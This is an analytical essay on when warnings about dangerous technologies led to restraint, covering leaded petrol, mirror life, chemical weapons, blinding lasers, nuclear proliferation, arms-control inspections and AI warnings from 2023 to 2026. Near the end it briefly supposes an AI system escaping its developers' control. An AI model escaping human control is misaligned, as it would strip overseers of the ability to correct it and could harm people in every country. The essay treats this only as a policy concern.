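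Now suppose that A turns out to be harmful and the government taxes it by 2 units. If the tax is in place before the first sale, B has a 75% chance of taking the market. If it arrives when A has just moved four users ahead, B's chance is 25%. If the government waits for another 20 sales, A has 30 users and B has 6. A buyer who prefers B then gains 37 − 2 = 35 from A and 16 from B, so the tax changes nothing. It would have to exceed 21 to make even the buyers who prefer B choose it.

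Arthur thought something like this had happened to cars. Petrol engines gained a small lead over steam in America between 1896 and 1898, and large manufacturers then switched to petrol. Later engineering studies suggested that steam might have done as well or better with the same development.

Other economists doubt that markets often get stuck with the wrong choice. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis examine an example of two technologies, A and B, from Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). The first buyer gains 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B becomes better once it has enough users, which means more than 30 on one reading of the numbers. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that buyers who could foresee this would choose B. If buyers could not, B's owner could subsidise the first ones and recover the money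 from later ones. With 100 expected users, B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 on inducements, and A's owner only 1,450. They also point out that the Betamax video recorder had a two-year head start over VHS in America and still lost, because VHS tapes played for longer.

That objection is a good one when a product's drawbacks fall on its buyers. It is much weaker when the product harms other people, because the owner of a cleaner product cannot charge them for the pollution they avoid. Ownership can even help the more harmful product if a company can control that product but not the alternative.

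### Years between first use and first warning

The next table orders several cases by how early somebody warned about the hazard. "Start" means the first sale, test or successful experiment, except for germ weapons, where it means the opening of the main American laboratory.

| Technology | Start | First serious warning | Gap in years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb | 1952 | 1949 | −3 | Built |
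| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1922 | −1 | Sales paused for about a year, then spread worldwide |
| Atomic bomb | 1945 | 1945 | 0 | Built and used |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | 1974 | 1 | Paused, then regulated, with most rules later lifted |
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | 1945 | 1954 | 9 | Three countries stopped in 1963 |
| American germ weapons | 1943 | 1967 | 24 | Renounced in 1969 |
| CFCs | About 1930 | 1974 | About 44 | Almost entirely phased out |

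Some of these dates are debatable. The date for the atomic bomb is the date of the Franck Report, which came a month before the first test. Einstein's letter came six years earlier, but it was mainly a warning about a rival. Recombinant DNA would move up the table if Robert Pollack's telephone call to Paul Berg in 1971 counted as the first warning.

Early warnings did not produce more restraint in these cases. People warned about four of the technologies before the start or within a year of it. Of these four, only recombinant DNA was restrained for more than about a year, and most of those limits were gone within a decade. All three later warnings led to lasting limits.

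The seven cases in the table are too few to show that late warnings work better, and most of them are famous because something dramatic happened. The table also omits technologies that nobody built and late warnings that governments ignored.

The late warnings had better evidence. By 1954 critics could point to sick fishermen, whereas Oppenheimer's committee was describing a bomb that nobody had built. This fits the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. The hydrogen bomb also shows the limits of the second half, because Truman could easily have stopped it and chose to go ahead.

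A technology's age is a poor measure of how entrenched it is. Americans gave up CFC sprays and a 26-year-old germ weapons programme without much difficulty, while farmers in southern Brazil came to depend on GM soybeans within a few years.

### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol is the strongest evidence against the idea that the timing of a warning is decisive. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and the warning about leaded petrol came before the first sale. The manufacturer did stop selling it, but it was back on sale about a year later.

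In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Knocking, in which some of the fuel in a cylinder explodes on its own, limited the power and efficiency of engines. In the autumn of 1922 a scientist at the U.S. Public Health Service warned that lead from exhausts might become a serious menace to public health. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, passed the concern on to the industry. Midgley replied that the average street would probably contain too little lead to detect, but admitted that nobody had done the experiments. The fuel went on sale in Ohio in February 1923.

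In October 1924 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made tetraethyl lead began to hallucinate and have convulsions. Five died and about 35 others fell seriously ill. Workers had already died at other plants. New York City, Philadelphia and the state of New Jersey banned leaded gasoline. In May 1925 the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil owned jointly, suspended sales, and Surgeon General Hugh Cumming called a conference in Washington.

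Everybody at the conference accepted that concentrated tetraethyl lead could kill factory workers, but they disagreed about whether the small amounts in exhaust were dangerous. The physiologist Yandell Henderson feared that lead would build up in people so slowly that leaded gasoline would be in use everywhere before anyone noticed the harm. An Ethyl executive called the additive a "gift of God". Robert Kehoe, a doctor who advised the company, said it should give up the product if somebody proved it dangerous, but not on the basis of opinions.

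Cumming appointed a committee of seven outside experts, who had about seven months to investigate. They examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, some of whom had worked with leaded petrol for around two years. They found no clear cases of poisoning from the fuel, and in January 1926 reported that there were "no good grounds" for banning it. But they warned that longer exposure or heavier use might still cause chronic disease, and asked for further studies at public expense.

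The companies resumed sales that year, but Congress never funded the studies. The industry instead funded research by Kehoe, who dominated the subject for about forty years. Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge's work includes a "Kehoe problem", in which a few experts control a field. Kehoe's findings led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure to lead.

By the late 1930s about 90% of American petrol contained lead. Carmakers designed engines that needed it, and refiners relied on it because other ways of preventing knock cost more. General Motors' engineers knew that ethanol also prevented knock, but no company could have controlled the supply of something any farmer could distil. The makers of tetraethyl lead could control its supply, so they could spend heavily to establish it, as Liebowitz and Margolis expected the owner of a superior technology to do.

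In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as was natural. But the first big change came because the Clean Air Act of 1970 forced carmakers to cut other exhaust gases. They chose to do it with catalytic converters. Lead ruins these, so General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now wanted unleaded fuel for its new cars. From 1974 the Environmental Protection Agency required larger petrol stations to offer it.

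To protect health, the agency also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in ordinary petrol. Ethyl sued and lost in 1976. In 1985 the agency cut the permitted amount by a further 90%, and the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell from 12.8 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to 2.8 around 1990, partly because manufacturers had also stopped sealing food cans with lead. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

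The second half of the dilemma describes this phase-out well, but the first half fits 1925 less well. Officials knew that lead was a poison and could have stopped its use in petrol cheaply, since few engines yet depended on it. They did not know what small doses would do over decades, and they left it to critics to prove harm. Nobody could have proved it in seven months, and the surest way to find out was to expose the whole population. The decision was hard to correct from the start, in Collingridge's terms, because the harm took a long time to appear and the lead stayed in the soil.

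### Warnings that officials did not act on

The European Environment Agency published two collections of such cases, in 2001 and 2013, under the title *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first describes how Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned about asbestos dust in 1898. Britain did not ban the last common type of asbestos until 1999. The second includes a chapter on leaded petrol. In many of the cases, someone gave a warning early enough to prevent much of the harm, but regulators waited for stronger proof.

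The agency mostly chose technologies that turned out to be harmful, so its histories cannot show how often early warnings are wrong. To address this gap, the 2013 volume reviewed 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms, and classified only four of them that way. The other 84 include cases where the evidence was still in dispute and cases where no regulator had acted, so they cannot all be counted as correct warnings.

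Genus and Stirling argue that writers on "responsible innovation", who want researchers and the public to discuss a technology's effects while it is still developing, constantly cite the Collingridge dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of Collingridge's work. These writers tend to treat the dilemma as a lack of information that early consultation could reduce. Collingridge also wrote about how competition narrows the choices people consider, and about experts who serve the organisations that pay them. Genus and Stirling also criticise Collingridge himself, who wanted the people a technology affects to have a say but did not explain how to identify them or how they could influence more powerful groups.

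The history of leaded petrol supports their criticism. The fuel's critics spoke early, at the 1925 conference, and their prediction was largely right, but they lacked the power to stop sales and the money to keep studying the fuel afterwards.

### Mirror life

Scientists are now warning about mirror life, a technology that does not exist. As Ireland (2026) explains in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, many molecules can come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life uses almost entirely one form of each, and mirror life would be cells built from the opposite forms. Immune systems evolved to recognise ordinary molecules and might fail to stop a mirror bacterium, which could infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment.

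In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. Some of them had hoped to make such bacteria one day. Particle News' *scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning* reports that researchers think they are at least a decade from being able to make them. If they are right, this warning came earlier than any in the table.

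So far the response has consisted mostly of statements and limits on funding. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American charity that funds science, will not fund the creation of mirror organisms. The U.S. National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million for related work in 2019. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. A statement signed at the 2025 Asilomar conference said nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium.

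The strongest official step came on 20 July 2026, when the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for several kinds of dangerous research on biological agents, including, in a footnote, the creation of mirror organisms. Scientists who fail to recognise and report prohibited work could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy does not ban privately funded research, and the government says that doing so would require further legislation. No government had passed a law against creating mirror life by September 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

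Scientists and officials want early rules on mirror life more than an early ban. In a survey of people who might conduct or oversee the research, reported in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), 80% thought governments should already be considering how to govern it. Only 27% wanted a ban at this stage on research aimed at making mirror organisms, while 31% opposed one and 42% were unsure. Asked how risky mirror life would be, 36% said they did not know. Collingridge would have expected such doubts at this early stage.

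More research would usually resolve such doubts, but in this case it could bring the danger closer. *Gap consolidation of the mirror life evidence base* (Fady, Winthrope and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists questions that scientists could study to prepare for mirror life without making it easier to create. *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (Evans, Callender and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public discussion of how to manage the earlier biotechnologies that might lead to mirror life. A reply, *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* (Issues in Science and Technology), objects that some people will break any rules. Other safeguards can limit the damage rule-breakers do with most technologies, but they might not be enough against mirror life.

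Collingridge's preferred method, to try something and correct the mistakes, would not work for an organism that multiplies and cannot be recalled. But he also advised against decisions that people cannot take in small steps, and that advice clearly applies here.

Mirror life is an easy test for early warnings because it has no users or manufacturers and, according to NTI's *Risky Business*, no practical benefit. If nobody ever makes it, that may be because of the early warning or because there was no reason to make it. Decisions about individual mirror-image molecules are harder, because some may be useful as medicines. If companies build businesses on these molecules, limiting the research that leads towards whole organisms will become more expensive.

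The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has convened an international group to recommend how to prevent mirror life while allowing useful research. The group's leaders include the heads of the European Research Council and of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen (Carnegie Endowment, *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*). *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) suggests starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for regulation. Voluntary limits on recombinant DNA, however, never led to a federal law.

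## Whether military relevance, unilateral feasibility or commercial stakes predict the outcome

Timing alone predicts little, since some of the earliest warnings failed and some late ones worked. Military relevance, unilateral feasibility and commercial stakes might predict more. The table scores fourteen cases on all three, based as far as possible on what decision-makers believed at the time. Three technologies appear twice because countries reacted to them differently. "Little effect" means the technology kept spreading despite the warning.

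| Case | Warning about | Military relevance | Unilateral feasibility | Commercial stakes in a limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1939–45 | Rival | High | Low | None | Acceleration |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Both | High | Disputed | None | Acceleration |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Rival | High | Low | Losses for missile makers | Acceleration |
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, 1954–63 | Hazard | High in 1954 | Low | None | Restraint |
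| American germ weapons, 1969 | Hazard | Low | High | None | Restraint |
| Soviet germ weapons, 1971 | Rival | Disputed | High | None | Acceleration |
| Recombinant DNA in the United States, 1974 | Hazard | Low | Low for one laboratory | Small | Restraint |
| CFCs, 1974–87 | Hazard | Low | High | Losses, later gains | Restraint |
| Methyl bromide, from 1992 | Hazard | Low | Unclear | Losses for growers | Restraint, but slow |
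| Leaded petrol in the United States, 1922–26 | Hazard | Low | High | Losses for its makers | Little effect |
| Nuclear power in Germany and Italy | Hazard | Low | Disputed | Losses for utilities | Restraint |
| Nuclear power in France | Hazard | Low | Low | Losses for the utility | Little effect |
| GM crops in the European Union | Hazard | Low | High | Losses for seed firms, not for shops | Restraint |
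| GM crops in the United States | Hazard | Low | Low | Losses for seed firms and farmers | Little effect |

Seven of the fourteen cases ended in restraint, so someone who always predicted restraint would be right half the time. A useful predictor has to be right more often than that.

### Military relevance

The prediction that governments will limit every technology except those their armed forces value highly is right in nine cases, wrong in four and unclear in one.

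Military relevance fails to predict the outcome for nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which the Joint Chiefs wanted to continue in 1954 and which three governments gave up nine years later. By then underground tests could serve most of the same purposes, but nobody could have counted on that when the alarm began. The other three failures are leaded petrol, French reactors and American GM crops, which mattered little to the armed forces but which other people wanted badly enough to ignore the warnings. The Soviet germ weapons programme is unclear, because commanders thought little of the germs they had while some expected much more from genetic engineering.

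High military relevance, or at least the hope of it, seems close to necessary for acceleration, since it was present in all four cases of acceleration. It is not sufficient, as the test ban shows, and low relevance does not guarantee restraint.

The type of warning predicts the four accelerations even better. All four followed a warning about a rival. None of the ten warnings about a hazard alone led mainly to acceleration, although fear of fallout did lead to some work on "clean" bombs. If four accelerations were assigned at random to the fourteen rows, the probability that they would match the four rows with rival warnings is 1 in 1,001.

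That number is weaker evidence than it seems. People seldom warn about a rival's technology unless they think it matters in war, so the type of warning and military relevance measure much the same thing. Three of the four accelerations were also American decisions about nuclear weapons made within 22 years, so they are closer to one case than to three.

### Unilateral feasibility

Unilateral feasibility is an informative predictor only if an outsider scores it. If the score comes from the actor's own beliefs, a high score predicts restraint almost by definition, because it means the actor would hold back whatever its rival did. When an outsider scores it, the predictor is right in seven cases, wrong in four and unclear in three.

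Leaded petrol and the Soviet germ programme show that high unilateral feasibility is not sufficient for restraint when the people with the most say do not want it. Giving up leaded petrol in 1925 would have cost the United States little, but the companies that profited from it did not bear most of the harm. The Soviet Union had a large nuclear arsenal and could probably have given up germ weapons as safely as the United States did, but the scientists and officers who argued for the programme stood to gain money and influence from it.

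Restraint is also possible when unilateral feasibility is low. Paul Berg's laboratory lost ground when it stopped alone, but biologists kept to a pause that everyone joined. Neither superpower would stop testing for long while the other continued, but both signed the test ban. When one party cannot easily stop alone, restraint usually has to come from an agreement, and the parties' ability to check on each other becomes very important.

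### Commercial stakes

The third prediction is that governments will not impose a limit that would cost firms a lot. It is right in seven cases, wrong in five and unclear in two, which is no better than always predicting restraint.

Three of the five cases in which warnings failed to restrain a technology involved weapons. No industry stood to lose much if the United States gave up the atomic or hydrogen bomb or the Soviet Union gave up biological weapons, yet all three programmes went ahead because governments were the customers. Commercial stakes predict the outcome better for civilian technologies, but even there the prospect of large losses did not always prevent restraint. German utilities, for example, had to close reactors in which they had invested heavily.

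Total losses also don't show who would bear them, and that distribution is probably a large part of why governments phased out CFCs faster than methyl bromide. Commercial stakes seem to predict how quickly a limit takes effect better than whether governments adopt one. They are neither necessary nor sufficient for either outcome.

The three technologies that appear twice in the table are a problem for all three predictors. Germ weapons, reactors and GM crops were much the same on both sides of each comparison, so their technical features cannot explain why the outcomes differed. One difference was who could object. Officials outside the armed forces could challenge the American germ programme but not the Soviet one, voters had a direct say over reactors in Italy but not in France, and labels let shoppers avoid GM food in Europe but not in the United States. This explanation comes from looking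 back at the outcomes, so it needs testing on other cases.

### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons seem to be a clear case in which military relevance failed to predict the outcome. Nixon kept them in 1969 because his generals wanted them, and the United States started producing new ones in 1987. Yet a treaty banning their development, production, possession and use opened for signature in 1993. All but four countries have joined it, according to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of arms control and technologies with both military and civilian uses.

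The generals' reasons for wanting the weapons help to explain the ban. In the First World War, armies formed special gas units to break the deadlock in the trenches. Gas had few other uses afterwards, and by 1969 American officials wanted it mainly to deter or answer a Soviet gas attack. In the rule H > B + p × L, B was fairly small and L was large, so each side needed the weapons mostly because the other side had them. If both could be confident that the other had given them up, most of that need would disappear.

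A weapon can therefore have high military relevance either because the armed forces want what it can do or because they want a reply to the same weapon in enemy hands. In the second case, it can still be a good candidate for a treaty, provided that the parties can verify compliance.

The negotiations fit this account. They began in 1980, with Western governments insisting on compulsory inspections, which the Soviet Union accepted in 1987. But the Cold War was ending at the same time, which made a Soviet gas attack less likely with or without a treaty. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush promised that the United States would not use chemical weapons, even in retaliation, once the treaty took effect. It is hard to separate the effect of inspections from that of better relations.

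### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them on a large scale. When Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject at a Red Cross conference in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996). Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, which led the campaign for a ban. At a meeting of government experts in January 1995, only the American delegation opposed having a ban at all.

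That spring a Chinese company, Norinco, advertised a portable laser that could injure enemy soldiers' eyes. On 31 August the United States signed a contract for 50 prototypes of a rifle-mounted laser, and the next day Defense Secretary William Perry announced that he supported a ban. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, called this a stunning reversal of a 22-year-old policy.

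News of a rival's weapon helped produce a limit in this case. Doswald-Beck thinks the Chinese and American products ended many governments' indifference by proving that the lasers were real and would spread quickly. The products did not start an arms race, perhaps partly because an American laser would do little to protect American soldiers' eyes from a Chinese one.

The armed forces were also giving up very little. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) reported that the United States had spent more than $400 million on battlefield laser weapons without fully fielding a single system, and judged their military usefulness "very limited". The group was campaigning for a ban, so its judgement is not neutral, but an American general also complained that money had been spent with nothing fielded.

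Perry said in his announcement that lasers for finding ranges and guiding weapons were vital, and the ban does not cover them. Human Rights Watch objected that his policy covered only "unenhanced vision", which seemed to protect the new rifle laser. The army described that laser as a weapon against optical equipment, but its beam could blind a soldier looking through binoculars. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the treaty has no verification and does not stop anyone from developing or stockpiling blinding lasers. The treaty mostly avoids restricting the lasers that interested the generals, so the case does more to support military relevance as a predictor than to undermine it.

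### Countries that could have built nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because their military relevance is clear. Between 1949 and 1964 the overwhelming majority of official and academic forecasts treated their spread as inevitable, according to a survey that Carl Robichaud cites in Asterisk. In 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara named eight countries that might have them by 1973. Only China and Israel did. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa later built six weapons and dismantled them. Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden never built any.

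After India's nuclear test, the CIA judged that ten more countries had both the ability and the incentive to build nuclear weapons. Since then only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have done so, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

Restraint is better measured among countries that started or considered a nuclear weapons programme than among all countries without the weapons. Most countries without them never had a use for them, so counting them all would exaggerate the result. In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas estimates that roughly 31 to 38 countries started or considered a programme. Ten countries, counting South Africa, have built their own nuclear weapons, so about 70% of the group did not build them.

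Robichaud attributes this mainly to four causes. The superpowers protected their allies on condition that they did not build nuclear weapons, exporters restricted the sale of key equipment, cheaters risked sanctions or air strikes, and most governments came to see acquiring the bomb as illegitimate. In the rule, protection by an ally reduces L, and export controls and sanctions reduce B.

Unilateral feasibility therefore depended partly on what other governments did. Japan could more easily do without nuclear weapons, despite having a nuclear-armed China nearby, because the United States had promised to defend it. A technology's score can change when somebody changes the incentives around it, so the score is less useful for forecasting and more useful for policy.

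Alliance protection does not explain every case. Britain and France built nuclear weapons despite belonging to NATO, and Sweden gave up its programme without belonging to any alliance. Sweden is also an exception to the pattern of warnings about rivals speeding development, because it had good reason to fear the Soviet Union and still stopped.

### Inspections that reveal too much

If military value does not rule out limits on weapons, something else must explain why such limits are so rare. An arms race costs both sides money and often leaves them about where they began, so both would do better to agree on the same balance without the expense. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections are the obstacle. Fear of cheating, the usual explanation, is not enough by itself, because inspectors could in principle catch cheating. But inspectors who see enough to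 rule it out may also see things that would help their own country win a war.

In their model, one country might secretly build a weapon while another watches. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, the first country keeps the agreement if

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

where λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, S is the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance, G is the gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.

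With the invented values λ = 0.1, S = 20, G = 100 and k = 1, the temptation is 9 and the left-hand side is 2 + 18τ, so the agreement works if the chance of detection, τ, is at least 39%. If the weapon is twice as valuable (G = 200), the temptation rises to 19 and the chance of detection must be at least 94%.

Suppose the country could safely admit enough inspectors for a 60% chance of detection, but admitting more would expose its defences. The two sides could then limit the first weapon but not the second. Military relevance still matters in this model because it raises the amount of checking an agreement needs. But even a very valuable weapon can be limited if it is easy to watch from outside or if inspectors would learn little else.

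Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide from spies. They failed to limit armies and air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so France wanted inspections. Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and it wanted to keep that secret.

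In the 1990s Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors, although it had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes by 1996. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the security office that had concealed the weapons also protected him. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as proof that he had something to hide.

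The last period is the Cold War. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. Negotiators later settled for regular access to one missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the others. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987. Khrushchev's resistance to test-ban inspectors fits the same pattern.

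The arms races in these three periods account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so much was at stake. But Coe and Vaynman claim only that the inspection problem could explain a substantial share of the failures, not that it caused 40% of the spending. They also chose their cases. The 1972 ban on biological weapons is hard for them to explain, since governments agreed to it without inspectors or any good way of spying on laboratories. The model can allow for this if American officials thought there was little temptation to cheat. They did think so, though they were wrong about the Soviet Union.

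### Weapons that look like civilian goods

Vaynman and Volpe ask which weapons are likely to cause this problem. They consider how easily an outsider can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Wide use matters because inspectors examining a widely used technology will also learn about many other things. The table shows the four combinations.

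| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: limits agreed | Warships: limits agreed, often with no inspectors |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970: almost no limits |

A nuclear power programme and a bomb programme can use the same enrichment plant, so inspectors have to go inside to check what it is being used for. They learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft by doing so. A ban on anti-satellite weapons is much harder to verify. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also destroy it, and by the 1980s inspecting satellites would have exposed a large part of each superpower's military system. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

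Chemical and biological weapons fall between these groups because they have few uses themselves but draw on industries whose products have many. Negotiators of the chemical weapons ban had to find a way to inspect thousands of factories without exposing trade secrets. Inspectors can ask to visit any site, but hosts may lock up documents and cover sensitive equipment. Chemical companies were already used to government inspectors and helped write the procedures, while the biotechnology industry fought inspections much harder.

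Industry opposition better explains why later attempts to add inspectors to the biological weapons treaty failed than why the treaty originally had none. In 1972 there was hardly a biotechnology industry to object. Soviet resistance to inspectors and the low American opinion of germ weapons better explain the lack of inspectors in the original treaty.

The theory is also somewhat too flexible in these mixed cases. Vaynman and Volpe expect one result if military concerns dominate and another if commercial concerns do, but they decide which dominated after looking at the negotiations. Their evidence is stronger for the other technologies, where the two scores give a single prediction.

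### Maas's 160 candidates

Lists of abandoned technologies suggest that restraint is more common than the famous arms races imply. Maas has described a survey with about 160 candidate cases. Examples in the Verfassungsblog essay include the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima; "death dust", radioactive material for poisoning an area; and a Soviet computer network that officials cancelled.

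The obvious objection is that there was little demand for most of these technologies. A bomb that could wreck a continent has few targets, so a government that turns it down may lose nothing. Many of the examples also had nothing to do with warnings. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for thousands of years, apparently because nobody thought of it, and English investors avoided mechanical sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas attributes only a few cases to real concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure. He calls the 160 "candidate" cases, says many need much more analysis, and describes his scores for the strength of restraint as subjective.

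AI Impacts set a stricter standard by looking for technologies that somebody had a large incentive to pursue. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs, GM crops and various weapons as plausible cases, but the group has investigated only nuclear power, geoengineering and challenge trials.

One way to answer the objection is to look for technologies that one country gave up and a similar country built. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people to make germ weapons, so they cannot have been worthless to every superpower. Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons programme, but France found such weapons attractive enough to build. The comparison is imperfect because the same weapon can be worth more to one country than to another, but it shows that the technology had some appeal. It can't show this for Teller's giant bomb, because no other country built one either.

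Maas also lists features that seem to have helped countries hold back unilaterally. Some technologies needed years of work with an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way, some belonged to a single institution that could cancel them, and some disgusted the public. The first feature suggests that the timing of profits matters too. Ethyl was making money from leaded petrol within a year or two of the first warning, whereas nobody was selling an early version of the 10-gigaton bomb.

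### Fourteen cases and how they got there

The cases in the first table are famous, and people usually remember a technology because it caused a dramatic success or failure. That selection alone could create a pattern. Suppose there were 100 warnings about military technologies and 100 about civilian ones, and half of each led to restraint, so military relevance made no difference.

Suppose that historians write about 80% of the weapons that governments built but only 10% of those they abandoned, because abandoned projects leave little behind except secret files. For civilian technologies, suppose they write about 50% of the successful limits and 20% of the warnings that had no effect. The written record would look like this.

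| | Restraint | No restraint | Share with restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Military technologies** | 5 | 40 | 11% |
| **Civilian technologies** | 25 | 10 | 71% |

Anyone reading that record would conclude that military relevance decides nearly everything.

Secrecy can also hide acceleration. Before 1989, a historian would probably have scored Soviet germ weapons as a case of restraint, because the Soviet Union had signed the treaty banning them. Other rows in the table may be wrong for the same reason.

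Vaynman and Volpe reduced selection bias by covering all 24 types of weapon that fit their definition instead of picking well-known cases. They also left out components such as semiconductors, which would have scored as hard to distinguish and widely used. No treaty limits these components, but governments had little reason to want one, so including them would have made the theory look better supported than it was. Even so, the researchers who scored the technologies already knew which ones governments had limited.

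The same is true of the scores in the first table, and several could reasonably be different. Depending on how the unclear cases are scored, military relevance correctly predicts the outcome in nine or ten of the fourteen cases, unilateral feasibility in seven to ten, and commercial stakes in seven to nine. Unilateral feasibility could therefore come first or tie for last. Fourteen cases are too few to rank the three, particularly when several involve the same governments and the same weapons.

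In a fairer test, people who do not know what happened next would score each decision using only documents from before it was made. That would be possible for Nixon's decision on germ weapons but not for the Soviet one, because the Soviet records are still closed.

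## Warnings about advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

Nobody knows yet whether the warnings about advanced AI will speed its development or restrain it, so AI is a fairer test of the predictors than the fourteen historical cases, although it is only one case. The table shows AI's scores on the predictors in late 2026 and what to expect based on the earlier cases.

| Condition | AI in late 2026 | What the earlier cases suggest |
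|---|---|---|
| Military relevance | High | Warnings about a rival speed development |
| Unilateral feasibility | Disputed | Lasting restraint needs an agreement that the parties can check |
| Commercial stakes in a limit | Large losses for developers, chipmakers and investors | Limits come slowly and spare the most profitable uses |
| Entrenchment | Deep for the industry, shallow for any single model | Stopping one product is easier than slowing the industry |

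AI has become more relevant to militaries. In early 2025, Leicht judged in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that ordinary progress in AI had fairly little military value compared with its economic effects. A year later, companies had models that were very good at finding weaknesses in software, an ability that armies and spies certainly want.

People disagree about whether a unilateral pause is feasible partly because they fear different things. In the rule H > B + p × L, people who expect the first country with very advanced AI to dominate the others set L very high, while people who mainly fear that developers will lose control of their systems set H high. But an American pause would not protect Americans from a Chinese system that escaped control, so even someone who expects a catastrophe may see little point in one country stopping alone.

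An agreement on AI would be as hard to verify as one on cyber weapons or drones because AI, like those technologies, has many uses, and its military versions look much like its civilian ones.

### Two statements in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not, and no leading laboratory paused. In 1974, by contrast, the biologists doing the riskiest experiments had signed the appeal to stop, and none of them yet had a product to sell. In May 2023 the heads of the three AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not commit them to do anything.

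Governments responded with meetings and reporting rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI was publicly calling for licences for powerful models at the time, and that governments held a summit on AI safety. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The two statements probably contributed to this mild restraint, though the sudden popularity of ChatGPT had already drawn officials' attention to AI.

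### Threats and risks

Americans described AI in two ways in these years. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) analysed 25 statements by government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and the press. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk" and "adversary", and counted how often pairs of codes appeared together.

| | Together with "risk" | Together with "threat" | Together with "adversary" |
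|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulation** | 66 | 7 | 1 |
| **Militarization** | 27 | 11 | 18 |

About three times as many passages mentioned "risk" as "threat" (1,135 against 383), which explains part of the difference. But regulation still came up about 6 times per 100 mentions of risk and only about 2 times per 100 mentions of threat. Speakers who mentioned an adversary hardly ever discussed regulation in the same passage.

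Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found both kinds of language inside the government, and thought the choice depended on which agency was speaking. Biden's order mostly used the language of risk. Technical organisations more often described AI as a danger to all of humanity, which calls for cooperation between countries, while officials worried about national security focused on competition. Two of the statements treated AI as an ordinary political subject.

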